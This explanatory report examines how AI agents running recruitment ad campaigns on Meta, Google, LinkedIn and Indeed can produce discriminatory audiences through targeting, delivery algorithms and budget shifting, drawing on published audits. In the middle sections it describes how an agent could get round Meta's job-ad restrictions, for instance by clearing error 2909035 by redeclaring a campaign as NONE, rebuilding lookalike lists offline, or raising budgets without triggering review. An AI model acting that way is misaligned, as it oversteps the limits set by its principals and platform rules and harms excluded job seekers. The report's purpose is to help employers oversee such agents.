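The test closest to real hiring built an audience from Facebook's own staff. The researchers generated every possible email address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, and Facebook matched about 11,000 of them to users. They built one Special Ad audience from this list and another from random phone numbers, then ran the same general job ad to both. The staff-based audience was 88% men, compared with 54% for the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the staff-based audience and 15% of the random one.

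Part of the skew in such tests comes from the platform's choice of viewers after targeting. A source list that was half men produced an audience that was about 70% men. But the two job ads had the same text and budget and ran at the same time, so most of the gap between 88% and 54% must come from the lists. Meta stopped letting advertisers create Special Ad Audiences in September 2022, with version 15 of its advertising interface, according to Meta's *Ad Account, Ad Campaigns*.

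### Meta's current rules for job ads

Meta now classes employment ads as a "special ad category", which means it restricts their targeting and adds controls on their delivery. According to Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated in May 2026, the restrictions apply to advertisers based in the United States and to ads that reach people in the United States, Canada or Europe. Elsewhere, employers can opt out.

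| Setting | Ordinary ad | Job ad in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A range chosen by the advertiser | 18 to 65+, with no other choice |
| Sex | Men, women or everyone | Everyone |
| Location | Postcodes, small circles and exclusions | At least a 15-mile radius, with no postcodes or exclusions |
| Interests | Interests, behavior and demographics | Only interests on an approved list |
| Uploaded lists | Allowed | Allowed if Meta considers the list eligible |
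| Lookalike audiences | Allowed | Not allowed |

The age rule applies even where an employer has a lawful minimum age. If the parcel company's drivers must be at least 21, it has to state that in the listing, because the ad must be open to people aged 18 and over. In Europe the minimum radius is 15 kilometers.

A circle with a 15-mile radius covers about 700 square miles. In most cities that includes many neighborhoods, which makes the circle much harder to use as a proxy for race than a few postcodes. But the rule fixes only the circle's size, so an agent could center it 15 miles north of the depot and exclude everyone to the south. Meta's list of restrictions also doesn't include placement, so the Instagram-only campaign remains possible.

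Uploaded customer lists are a larger gap. Since March 2025, Meta has barred certain lists from US job ads unless the advertiser certifies that they are eligible. An agent can check a list's `is_eligible_for_sac_campaigns` field, which shows whether Meta permits the list but not how many women are on it.

An agent with access to company data could also rebuild the banned lookalike tool outside Meta. It could rank everyone in a customer database by how much they resemble current drivers, then upload the top 5,000 as an ordinary list. Vendors promote something similar for selling products. Levitan and Patel quote an executive at the data company Snowflake who values the connection to Meta partly because it helps agents "identify high-value audiences". Before using a list to target a job ad, an employer should therefore ask how the agent chose the people on it and compare the list's make-up with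 that of the local workforce.

### When the agent does not declare a job ad

All these restrictions depend on one field. Every campaign request is supposed to include a special ad category, but Meta accepts NONE or an empty list as the value. The parcel company's agent could declare the campaign correctly, as here (the requests leave out routine lines such as the budget):

```
POST /act_ACCOUNT/campaigns
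name=Delivery drivers
objective=OUTCOME_TRAFFIC
status=PAUSED
special_ad_categories=["EMPLOYMENT"]
special_ad_category_country=["US"]
```

Or it could send this:

```
POST /act_ACCOUNT/campaigns
name=Delivery drivers
objective=OUTCOME_TRAFFIC
status=PAUSED
special_ad_categories=["NONE"]
```

The targeting goes into a separate request for the ad set, which can be identical in both cases:

```
POST /act_ACCOUNT/adsets
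campaign_id=CAMPAIGN
name=Near the depot
targeting={"genders":[1], "age_min":21, "age_max":45,
  "geo_locations":{"zips":[{"key":"US:94304"}]}}
```

Meta rejects the ad set under the first campaign with error 2909035. According to the accompanying messages, advertisers cannot select a sex, an age range or this kind of location for a job ad. Under the second campaign, the same settings are valid, so the ad can run for men aged 21 to 45 in one postcode unless Meta notices that it is a job ad.

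An agent could send the second version without intending to evade the rules, because much of Meta's documentation shows campaigns with no category. The sample request in Meta's *Basic Ad Creation*, updated in June 2026, leaves the field out. The campaign reference marks the field as required, but its sample sends an empty list. In Meta's *Command Reference*, which covers the company's command-line tool, the category is optional, with the advice "Omit when none apply". These samples are fine for a shop selling shoes, but an agent that copies them after a manager has asked only for a traffic campaign is likely to leave a job ad undeclared.

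The error message creates another risk. An agent told to get the campaign running can clear error 2909035 by deleting the forbidden targeting settings or by recreating the campaign with its category set to NONE. The second option keeps the cheaper audience. The agent's instructions should therefore allow it to change the targeting but never the category.

Meta uses human reviewers and machine learning to find undeclared job ads, and may pause those it finds until the advertiser corrects them. It does not say how many it misses. In 2018 an ACLU lawyer told the Associated Press that the automatic flagging "isn't working", but that was before the present system. Some job ads are also hard to recognize. One Uber ad from 2018 began "Driving toward something? Make extra money when it works for you", which does not make clear that it is a job ad.

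A missed ad may also not be reviewed again for some time. According to Meta's *Best Practices*, changing an ad's text, image or targeting triggers a new review, but changing its budget, bid or schedule does not. If the first review misses the driver ad, the agent can raise its spending from $50 to $500 a day without triggering another review.

The employer's best chance to catch the mistake is before the ad starts. According to Meta's *Ad creation and management*, campaigns that agents create through Meta's server begin paused, and the agent's software asks for confirmation before activating them. But a reviewer can easily miss the special ad category, because the command-line tool's standard campaign list shows only the name, status, objective, budget and start time. To see the category, the reviewer has to add `--fields special_ad_categories`.

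The reviewer should then open each ad set and read the targeting settings, not the agent's summary of them. A job ad should have no entry for sex or age, no postcodes, and a circle centered on the workplace unless there is a stated reason to center it elsewhere. If the ad set contains a custom audience, the reviewer needs to find out who is on the list and where it came from, because the ID number doesn't show either. The log of failed requests is also worth reading, because a campaign that hit error 2909035 and then reappeared with NONE is the clearest sign that the agent got around the rules.

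The command-line tool's update command has no option for changing a campaign's category. Meta advises advertisers to correct the category by creating the campaign again, or by adjusting each ad set's targeting to comply and then changing the category. The `tune_for_category` setting makes those targeting changes automatically, for example by resetting the audience to all sexes and widening a radius that is too small.

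Better still, the model shouldn't choose the category at all. The account controls that Levitan and Patel describe can make an agent read-only or require approval for its actions, but they don't control which category it enters. The employer can keep a separate ad account for recruitment and have ordinary software write EMPLOYMENT into every request from it. Declaring the category for an ad that doesn't need it has little downside. Sapiezynski and colleagues ran their Google Search ad on Facebook under the restricted categories, and Facebook did not check whether it belonged there.

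### Google, LinkedIn and Indeed

A declaration on Meta does not apply to other platforms, so an agent that advertises on several has to follow different rules on each. In 2017 ProPublica bought job ads on Google and LinkedIn that excluded people over 40, and both sites approved them instantly. Google said it did not prevent age targeting. LinkedIn then required employers who wanted an age range to affirm that the ad was not discriminatory. A year later both sites still let advertisers exclude men or women, according to Arkansas Online (2018). Both said they removed illegal ads when they found them, and LinkedIn said a person or an algorithm reviewed every ad.

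Google went further in 2020, when it barred employment advertisers in the United States and Canada from targeting by sex, age, parental status, marital status or postcode. Like Meta's similar approach, this works only if the platform knows that the ad is for a job. LinkedIn's 2017 control relied on the employer's word. A recruiter who has to affirm that an age limit is lawful may stop to think about it, but an agent may fill in the field without considering whether the limit is lawful. An employer should not let an agent make such statements for it.

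On the job board Indeed, employers pay to promote listings, and job seekers find them largely by searching for a type of work and a place. The site has no age or sex filter for an agent to misuse, but the agent can still narrow the audience through the job title, the location and the qualifications it marks as required. It can also write an unlawful preference into the text, as the recruiter at Arthur Grand did on Indeed.

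## How platforms decide who sees a job advertisement

The parcel company's agent has now declared its driver ad as a job ad and opened it to every adult within 25 miles of the depot. The platform then chooses which of them will see it, a step known as delivery. Meta's limits on targeting make delivery matter more, because they widen the audience the software chooses from.

For a long time, nobody outside the platforms could show that ad delivery caused harm. When the US housing department sued Facebook over discriminatory ads in March 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" against its delivery system, but the first detailed evidence appeared within a week.

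### The auction

Whenever a user's feed has room for an ad, the platform holds an automatic auction among the ads whose audience includes that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. According to Instagram's help page on machine learning in ads, the winner is the ad with the highest "total value". *Your Guide to Facebook Bid Strategy* gives the formula:

> total value = (bid × estimated action rate) + user value

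The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. Many advertisers set only a budget and let the platform bid for them. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will click if the ad appears. User value, which Instagram's page calls ad quality, is an estimate of how good the ad is for the person who sees it. For example, it falls if people hide the ad or if the text is sensational.

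Each time it shows an ad, the platform can expect to earn the bid multiplied by the probability of a click. A $2 bid with a 3% chance of a click is worth 6 cents.

Suppose Mark and Julia both live five miles from the depot and have driving licences. The parcel company bids $2 a click, a meal-kit company bids $1, and the platform credits each ad with 1 cent for quality.

| Viewer | Parcel company's ad | Meal-kit ad | Ad shown |
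|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | $2 × 3% + $0.01 = $0.07 | $1 × 4% + $0.01 = $0.05 | Driving job |
| Julia | $2 × 1% + $0.01 = $0.03 | $1 × 4% + $0.01 = $0.05 | Meal kit |

The company did not exclude Julia, and it bid the same amount for her as for Mark. She sees the meal kit ad because the software estimates that she is a third as likely to click on the job ad. It may have based this estimate on her activity on and off Meta's apps, without using her sex. To show her the job ad instead, the company would have to bid more than $4.

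At these prices the cut-off is a predicted click rate of 2%. Someone at 2.1% sees the job ad and someone at 1.9% does not, so a small difference in predictions can produce a large difference in the audience. The cut-off is less sharp in real auctions because the competing ads change all day, but if predictions for women are slightly lower on average, women will still repeatedly miss out on the ad. Women can also cost more to reach because other advertisers bid more for them, which would skew the audience even if the predictions were equal.

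According to Instagram's page, the predictions improve as more people see an ad and respond to it. A new ad has no responses yet, so the first predictions must come from its content and from how people reacted to other ads. If those predictions lead the software to show the driving ad mostly to men, most early clicks will also come from men, and the software will learn from those clicks.

This process does not depend on who placed the ad. According to *Bidding*, a Facebook page for developers, the auction treats ads created through the company's programming interface, as an agent's would be, the same as any others. Other companies use similar methods. According to Google's *About the Display Network ad auction*, Google ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and quality score, and shows them to the users for whom they are most relevant. LinkedIn also takes an ad's predicted performance into account.

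### Same audience, different jobs

In *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali, Korolova and colleagues tested ad delivery on Facebook by buying ads as any advertiser could. They spent a little over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, keeping the targeting the same while changing the content.

For the job ads, the researchers built an audience from about 1.8 million North Carolina voter records, half from white voters and half from Black voters. Facebook reports viewers' sex but not their race, so the researchers drew the white voters only from two television markets, Raleigh–Durham and Wilmington, and the Black voters only from four others, including Charlotte and Greensboro. Facebook's regional figures then showed roughly how many viewers of each race an ad had reached.

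The experiment covered 11 kinds of work, from lawyer to janitor, and each ad linked to real vacancies. The ad for each job had five versions, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or no person. All the ads ran during the same 24 hours, with the same bidding and target audience.

The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% men and 72% white. The audience for the supermarket cashier ads was 85% women, and the audience for the taxi driver ads was 75% Black. The janitor ads reached an audience that was more than 65% women and more than 75% Black. Competition from other advertisers can't explain these gaps, since all the ads faced the same competitors for the same people on the same day.

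The figures for sex are more reliable than those for race. White and Black voters in this audience lived in different places, so an ad that appealed more to people in Charlotte than in Raleigh would have seemed to appeal more to Black users. Ali and colleagues addressed this problem in their housing ads by running each one twice, with the races swapped between the regions, but they ran the job ads only one way. Geography is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between lumber and taxi work, but it could have shifted the percentages. They also warned that their results described their own ads, and that other lumber ads might reach different people.

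To find the source of the gender skew, researchers tested two ads with obvious stereotypes, one for bodybuilding and one for cosmetics. When the ads contained only a web link and a blank picture, men made up 48% of the audience for the bodybuilding ad and 40% for the cosmetics ad. Restoring the headline and text changed little. After the picture was restored, the bodybuilding ad's audience was more than 75% men and the cosmetics ad's was more than 90% women.

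Two further tests showed that the platform's software was responsible. In the first, the researchers let both ads run for six and a half hours and then swapped their pictures. Within an hour the proportions of men and women in their audiences had reversed, although men and women were clicking at about the same rates as before. In the second, they made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square while the image data stayed in the file. When they targeted all US users, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male themes reached audiences that were about 58% men, and those with stereotypically female themes about 44%. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so the software must have classified the images and chosen the viewers accordingly.

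The web link and the picture affect who sees the parcel company's advertisement, even though neither appears among the targeting settings. If an agent replaces the picture on Wednesday, the audience may be different by that afternoon, while every setting the reviewer approved on Monday remains the same.

### Same job, different employers

Lumber work and cashier work require different skills. If more of the men in the audience had experience in lumber work, a platform could say that it showed them the lumber ads because they were qualified. This would be a serious defence, since employers are allowed to choose applicants by qualification. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) describes an audit designed to test it.

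The researchers advertised the same kind of job at two companies, one with many women on its staff and one with few. Suppose 70% of the people who see a driving ad are men. That could be because more men were online that day, men were cheaper to reach, more men had the right licence, or the software associates driving with men. One ad isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. If a second driving ad with the same requirements is targeted at the same audience at the same time, the people online, the competing advertisers and the supply of licences are the same for both ads. Any difference in who sees them must come from something else.

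Let *o* be the share of women among qualified people who were online, and let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the shares of women among those who saw the first and second ads. If a platform used only qualifications to decide who sees the ads, *s*₁ and *s*₂ would both roughly equal *o*. Outsiders can't observe *o*, but they can test for this by comparing *s*₁ with *s*₂.

| Job | Employer with more women | Employer with fewer women |
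|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Instacart: over 50% of drivers | Domino's: 2% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Netflix: 35% of technical staff | Nvidia: 19% of all staff |
| Sales associate | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewelry stores generally | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships generally |

The researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn in February 2021, with a different audience each time. The audiences came from North Carolina voter lists and contained roughly equal numbers of men and women. The researchers declared the ads as job ads and gave each one a $50 budget, neutral text and a picture of the company's logo or office.

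All nine runs on Facebook showed a statistically significant difference, and each time the ad from the employer with more women on its staff reached the larger share of women. Instacart's ad went to relatively more women than Domino's did, though both companies were hiring people to deliver food by car. Differences in qualifications could not explain this.

On LinkedIn, eight of the nine runs showed no significant difference. The ninth, for the sales jobs, just passed the significance threshold, and the paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference. In nine tests at that threshold, chance alone would produce at least one significant result more than a third of the time.

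The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence than the Facebook one. LinkedIn doesn't report viewers' sex, so the researchers built an audience of men from half of the state's counties and women from the other half, then inferred viewers' sex from their location. LinkedIn hides the county when two or fewer people there saw an ad, which left out between 31% and 44% of impressions in one set of runs. In those runs, women made up 54% of identifiable viewers for the Instacart ad and 49% for the Domino's ad. The gap was in the expected direction, but with so few viewers it would have had to be about six or seven points to be statistically significant. The study therefore rules out a skew on LinkedIn as large as Facebook's, but could have missed a small one.

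Imana and colleagues also tested whether the advertiser's goal caused the gaps. They had first asked for "conversions", which tells the platform to look for people likely to act on the ad. They then repeated the Facebook runs with the goal of "reach", which tells it to show the ad to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but for every kind of job they were still statistically significant in at least two of the three runs. An agent told to get applications cheaply is likely to choose conversions, the goal that produced the larger skew. Choosing reach would reduce the skew but show the ad to more people who will never apply.

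A comparison between two ads is more reliable when the jobs are more alike. Selling cars and selling jewelry both require sales skills, but knowing about engines helps with selling cars. The Domino's figure comes from a British report on pay, although the ads ran in North Carolina. The two software engineering jobs are probably the best match, and their ads showed the same pattern.

### The person in the picture

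Employers often choose a picture to show whom they would welcome. For example, a company that wants more women drivers might picture a woman at the wheel. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues tested how Facebook's delivery system responds to the apparent age, sex and race of the person shown in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization* (2022). They used stock photographs and realistic computer-generated faces, which let them change one trait at a time.

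Facebook showed pictures of Black people more to Black users, but it did not always match pictures to similar viewers. Kaplan and colleagues found that pictures of children went more to women and pictures of teenage girls went more to middle-aged men.

A hiring agent can generate the picture for a job ad itself, so the faces may get less scrutiny than if a person had picked a photograph. For example, the agent may ask an image model for a "friendly delivery driver outside a van" and get a young white man, because many pictures of drivers look like that. His age, sex and race can all affect who sees the ad, even though nobody chose them. If the agent then makes ten versions and keeps the one with the lowest cost per click, it is in effect choosing the ad's audience through the person pictured.

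Changing the person pictured in a job ad has only a limited effect on who sees it. Ali and colleagues pictured women and Black workers in some of their lumber ads, but all of those ads still went mainly to white men. The type of job evidently affected delivery more than the person pictured did. The parcel company would do well to save every generated picture with its prompt, and to compare the audiences of versions that show different people before the agent discards any of them.

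### Audits since 2021

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, who had paired the job ads, used the same method to study race in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024). For-profit colleges in the United States enroll a larger share of Black students than public universities do. The researchers paired ads for the two kinds of school and found that Meta showed the for-profit ads to relatively more Black users.

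By 2024 Meta was using its Variance Reduction System for ads on jobs, housing and credit, but not for education. The system brings an ad's viewers closer to the make-up of its eligible audience. The audit therefore shows how Meta's ordinary delivery still behaved without this correction. If an agent files a driver ad under the category NONE, the ad also gets ordinary delivery, so neither the correction nor the targeting limits apply.

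Evidence on job ads themselves has grown slowly. The research group AlgorithmWatch reproduced the Facebook findings with European users in 2020, when its ad for truck drivers reached more than ten men for every woman. The campaign group Global Witness later ran job ads on Facebook in several countries, and European equality bodies relied on the results. Academic researchers have mostly turned to other questions. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) reviews the evidence on job advertising, and the newest study it cites is the 2021 audit by Imana and colleagues. Galdón-Clavell's own audit covered a later stage of hiring, the shortlisting of candidates by Barcelona's public employment service. It found almost no difference between men and women overall, but women in the middle salary range were shortlisted at about 79% of the men's rate.

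An audit of ads could hide the same thing. Imana and colleagues asked whether delivery systems optimize delivery more for ads for well-paid or scarce jobs, but their three pairs of ads were too few to answer the question. Finding no discrimination in ads for drivers would be weak evidence about the parcel company's ads for depot managers.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets researchers run calculations on a company's records without seeing any individual's. LinkedIn let outsiders use it to analyze data on 70 million occasions when the platform ranked items for a user's feed, and one of the questions concerned the choice of algorithm for serving job ads. The published results cover the mix of industries on the platform, where technology, finance and law were two to three times as common as in the US workforce. They don't show whether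 men and women saw the same job ads. The method could answer that question far better than an inference from county names, if LinkedIn allowed the analysis.

The last independent audit of who sees job ads on LinkedIn dates from February 2021. The research on Google is older. In 2015 researchers found that simulated female users saw fewer ads for high-paying jobs, but they could not tell whether the advertisers or Google had caused it. AlgorithmWatch examined Google again in 2020. There appears to be no independent audit of job-ad delivery on Indeed, TikTok, X, Reddit or Microsoft. An agent can buy ads on most of these platforms as easily as on Meta, and a cautious employer would not take the lack of findings as evidence that they deliver job ads fairly.

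Even the Facebook results describe software that Meta has since partly replaced. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta began using a much larger prediction system on Instagram, called the Adaptive Ranking Model. Social Media Today's *Meta highlights improvements to its ad serving program* reports Meta's figures of 3% more conversions and a 5% higher click rate among targeted users. Better predictions could reduce the skew by identifying individual women who want driving work, or increase it by finding subtler signs of the traits that separate men from women. No published audit has tested which happened.

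### The case for predicted interest

Platforms can reasonably reply that people differ in what they want to see. Ali and colleagues ran three ads for lists of the year's best albums to their evenly mixed audience. White users made up 45% of those who saw the ad for the general list, 80% for the country list and 13% for the hip-hop list. Few people would object to this, and the researchers accepted that it could be relevance prediction working as intended. Far more men than women drive for a living, so a higher predicted click rate for men may be accurate. Showing the driving ad at random would raise the cost of each application and show some people a job they don't want.

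A prediction that is accurate about a group can still keep Julia from seeing a job she would have liked. Users can delete interests that the platform has assigned to them, but they can't see or correct a prediction that they are *not* interested in something. A driver who misses a vacancy loses much more than a music fan who misses a list of albums.

The audits also cast doubt on how closely delivery follows real interest. The software sorted the invisible pictures before anyone had responded to them, and after the picture swap the audience changed far more than the click rates did. Neither result is conclusive. The click rates come only from people the software had already picked, so they are little evidence of interest among the people it passed over. Measuring interest properly would require showing a job ad to a random sample of the audience and counting the applications from men and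 women. Ali and colleagues suggested random delivery as a possible remedy for skewed ads, and it would also provide this measurement.

The paired audits don't measure interest either. They show that qualifications can't explain why Facebook sent Instacart's ad to more women than Domino's ad. Women may have been more likely to click on Instacart's ad, perhaps because they knew women who worked there. Imana and colleagues argue that this would be no defense, because who already works at a company has nothing to do with whether an applicant can do the job. If that argument holds in law, a platform could be discriminating even if its predictions were perfectly accurate.

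Quaresmini, Schiaffonati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Distributive Justice*, point out that an ad can reach two groups equally and still do harm by presenting the job as meant for one of them. Their example is a British car ad that the advertising regulator banned for its stereotyped roles for men and women. A driver ad full of young men could reach as many women as men and still put the women off.

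If the parcel company ran its ad beside a rival's and both audiences were 80% men, the paired test would show no difference, because it compares the two ads only with each other. To find out whether 80% is too high, the company has to compare its viewers with the people who could have seen the ad.

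## How shifting the budget changes who applies

Once applications arrive, the parcel company's agent can compare the cost per application on each channel and move the remaining budget to the cheaper one. The agent needs no information about anyone's sex, race or age for this, but if the cheaper channel attracts mostly men, the share of men among applicants still grows.

Suppose the company advertises on two channels. Channel A, a group of sports and gaming sites, costs $10 per application, and 80% of its applicants are men. Channel B, a local community page, costs $14 per application, and 35% of its applicants are men. The company hoped to pay $5 per application, so the agent will look hard for savings.

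| Split of the $2,000 | Applications | From women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 on each channel | 171 | 66 | 61% |
| $1,800 on A, $200 on B | 194 | 45 | 77% |

Shifting the budget raises applications by 13%, with 44 more men and 21 fewer women applying. A report that counts only total applications would make this look like a success. At a hiring rate of one applicant in ten, the company gains about two drivers.

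An application from a woman costs $50 on channel A, where only one applicant in five is a woman, and about $21.50 on channel B. Channel A is cheap only for applications from men. The agent is instructed to count every application the same, so nothing prompts it to check for this difference.

The example assumes that prices stay constant. In practice, channel A would become more expensive as the agent ran out of people there who were ready to apply, and the agent should stop moving money once the next application would cost $14 on both channels. *DARA* (2026), a system in which a language model allocates ad budgets, has prompts for both situations. One instructs the model to move money from the time period with the lowest reward to the one with the highest. Another includes a reminder that rewards fall as spending rises, and instructs the model to even out rewards across periods. DARA divides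 money among periods rather than channels, but the same instructions would suit the parcel company's agent.

### Why women can cost more to reach

The economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker tested who sees a neutral job ad when software looks for the cheapest viewers. Their ad promoted careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics and targeted both men and women. It ran on Facebook in 191 countries, as well as on Instagram, Twitter and Google's ad network. Men saw it 20% more often than women, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*.

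Lambrecht and Tucker attribute the gap to ad prices. Women make more household purchases, so other advertisers bid more to reach them, and software that stretches a fixed budget shows the ad to more men, who are cheaper to reach. Women's interest in the subject does not explain the gap, because on almost all the platforms, women who saw the ad were more likely than men to click on it.

Prices differed by platform. A click on Google apparently cost 19 cents from a man and 20 cents from a woman, and Google showed the ad about 38,000 times to men and 29,000 times to women. The gap in click prices was widest on Instagram, at 95 cents for a man and $1.74 for a woman. Twitter was an exception in that more women than men saw the ad, even though a thousand impressions cost about 70 cents for women and 60 cents for men.

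On Facebook, a click cost about 12 cents from either sex, and a tiny fraction of a cent more from women. Women also clicked more often, so impressions shown to them cost more. For example, at 12 cents a click, a thousand impressions would cost $2.40 for women if 20 clicked and $1.80 for men if 15 clicked.

Lambrecht and Tucker observed prices but did not vary them. To test their price explanation, Ali and colleagues ran the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The larger the budget, the smaller the share of men who saw the ad. This fits the explanation, since only a tiny budget can be spent entirely on the cheapest viewers. The result conflicts with Tucker's remark to Scientific American that spending more would not change the proportion of women. The experiment is the better guide, at least for Facebook and for budgets of this size. An agent that divides $2,000 among dozens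 of tiny campaigns may therefore reach a higher proportion of men than one that runs a few larger ones.

The price difference extends beyond one ad. Mehrjoo, Cuevas and Cuevas (2024) collected Facebook's advertising prices for more than 4.5 million audiences. IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, reports that women generally cost more to reach, especially in highly developed countries. The study did not find this in Middle Eastern and African countries with low levels of development. Its prices cover advertising in general, so the extra cost of an application from a woman driver is still a guess, as are the prices in the worked example.

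### Tests of ad versions

An agent can produce the same effect within a single channel by testing versions of an ad. In an A/B test, the platform randomly divides users into groups, and each group can see only one version. But the platform still chooses which members of each group see the ad. Braun and Schwartz (2025), in *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?*, call the result "divergent delivery". Each version goes to a different mix of people, so one may win only because its audience was more likely to respond.

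Suppose the parcel company's agent tests two pictures, one of a van on a motorway and one of a driver handing over a parcel. With either picture, 3% of men and 1% of women who see the ad will click. The platform shows the van picture to 800 men and 200 women, and the parcel picture to 400 men and 600 women. The van picture gets 26 clicks and the parcel picture gets 18, so the agent drops the parcel picture although the two are equally persuasive. Even if the parcel picture raised women's click rate to 1.5%, it would get only 21 clicks and the agent would still drop it.

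Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, 2025) measured how common such differences are by comparing the people who saw each version in 181,890 A/B tests on Meta. They used 86 characteristics, including sex and age. The differences between versions exceeded 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful gap, in 22% of comparisons. The figure was only 0.16% in tests that compared people eligible to see an ad with a randomly chosen group from whom Meta withheld it.

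Four of the five researchers worked for Meta, one of them part-time, which gave them data that outsiders lack. They consider divergent delivery useful to advertisers because it shows how each version will perform in normal use. The imbalance disappeared when certain settings were identical across versions, but only three tests in the sample met those conditions. The study covered ads in general, so the figures for job ads may differ.

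If the agent also writes the versions, its wording can influence who sees them. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, found that cues written by a language model moved delivery towards the intended audience by up to 8% without any targeting instructions, although the platform's predictions limited the effect. An agent that bases each new set of versions on the last winner could repeat that shift several times.

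### Learning from past applicants

Agents can also learn from hiring results. A model trained on past applicants selects more people like those who succeeded, and it gets new information only about the people it selects. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) used records from a large American company recruiting consultants, financial analysts and data scientists to compare the company's recruiters with a model that chose the applicants it rated most likely to be hired. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 9.4% of those the recruiters interviewed and 4.2% of those the model would have interviewed.

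Li and colleagues then built a model that gave extra credit to applicants whose chances of being hired were uncertain, so that it would learn about them. This raised the Black and Hispanic share of those chosen to 24.3%. The researchers estimated that the company would eventually hire 27% of the applicants this model chose, compared with 32% for the ordinary model and 10% for the company's recruiters. Both models also raised the share of women, so learning from past results does not disadvantage every group. The study covered interview selection, and nobody appears to have repeated it for ad budgets.

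The problem seems to carry over, based on the arithmetic of the driver campaign. With only $200, channel B yields about 14 applications. If one applicant in ten is good enough to hire, there is a 23% chance that none of the 14 is. An agent that sees no hires from B may cut its budget to zero, and it will then never get the results that would correct the mistake. With $1,000 and 71 applications, the chance that none is good enough is below one in a thousand.

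### What is known about agents that run campaigns

No published study appears to measure discrimination by a language-model agent running an advertising or recruitment campaign. Researchers have measured the price of reaching women with ads, how audiences differ between versions of an ad, and the effect of training a screening model on past hires. The claim that an agent would combine these effects and widen a gap among applicants is an inference from those results and from the goal the agent is given.

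The closest thing to direct evidence is Technically's *I Let Claude Code Autonomously Run Ads for a Month* (2026), a marketing consultant's account of a small experiment. The consultant gave an agent $1,500 and control of a Meta ad account for 31 days, and told it to find newsletter subscribers as cheaply as possible. The agent could check who was signing up from the start, but it pursued low cost without doing so until day 16. By then it had been spending money to attract cleaning companies and recruitment agencies, which were not the intended readers. The account does not cover sex, race or age, and one campaign proves little.

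Larger studies have measured other things. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on real requests for advertising analysis, and the best model answered 76.9% correctly on the first try. Newer models probably do better. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads made by teams of people with ads made by people working with AI. The two kinds performed about equally well in a field test on X with about 4.9 million impressions.

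*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) measured discrimination in decisions about candidates, loans and patients by changing only the names on otherwise identical profiles. In hiring, the differences were small, and profiles with names that suggested white men scored lowest. A model could pass such a test and still send 90% of a budget to a mostly male channel, because moving the budget involves no decision about any individual.

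### What different instructions would cost

The company can change what it asks for, require a minimum spend on each channel, or limit how fast the budget shifts. The table shows these remedies applied to the driver campaign.

| Instruction | Spent on A | Applications | From women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest applications | $1,800 | 194 | 45 | 77% |
| Cheapest hires, if B's applicants are 1.5 times as likely to be hired | $200 | 149 | 88 | 41% |
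| Half of all applications from women | $526 | 158 | 79 | 50% |
| At least 40% of the budget on each channel | $1,200 | 177 | 61 | 65% |
| A's weekly budget rises by at most 20% | $1,342 | 181 | 57 | 68% |

Employers want to hire drivers, so cost per hire is a more natural target than cost per application. Channel B costs 1.4 times as much per application, so it becomes the better buy if its applicants are more than 1.4 times as likely to be hired. If the company hires 10% of A's applicants and 15% of B's, putting $1,800 on B yields 46 fewer applications but about one more hire. If the two groups are equally likely to be hired, A remains the better buy. Cost per hire is also slow to measure, because the company may have spent the $2,000 before it has hired enough people to compare the channels.

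It is hard to predict how a campaign's objective will affect its audience. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) compared two Google campaigns for a state's small-business website, identical except that one sought clicks and the other sought conversions, defined here as further clicks within the site. Among viewers whose sex Google had inferred, men made up 55% in the campaign for clicks and 48.6% in the one for conversions. In the Facebook job ads that Imana and colleagues ran, seeking conversions produced more skew than seeking reach. A change of objective is therefore a reason to check again who is applying.

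The company could also include the result it wants in the agent's objective. Livni Navon, Peale and colleagues (2023), in *Bidding Strategies for Proportional Representation in Advertisement Campaigns*, designed bidding software that stays within a budget while meeting targets for each group, and tested it in simulations. Setting a target of half of all applications from women would leave the parcel company with 36 fewer applications. The agent would then be acting on applicants' sex, which raises legal questions, as does splitting the budget by demographic group.

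**A minimum for each channel.** Keeping at least $800 on channel B means 17 fewer applications, or one or two fewer hires, but 16 more women apply. The agent can follow this rule without information about applicants' sex, and it keeps receiving results from both channels. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) offers some theoretical support. In its mathematical model of hiring, one of the best strategies is to try each group in turn until there is enough information to choose. But a minimum helps only if someone picks the channels well, since guaranteeing half the budget to each of two sports sites would still attract mostly men.

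Limiting how fast an agent can shift the budget mainly gives someone time to look at the applicants and step in. The agent in the newsletter experiment raised its daily budget by 20% at a time, from $50 to $60. Suppose the parcel company spends $500 a week, starts with an even split and lets channel A's budget grow by 20% a week. Over four weeks, this limit results in 13 fewer applications but 12 more women applying. In a fifth week, though, it would let the agent put the whole $500 on A.

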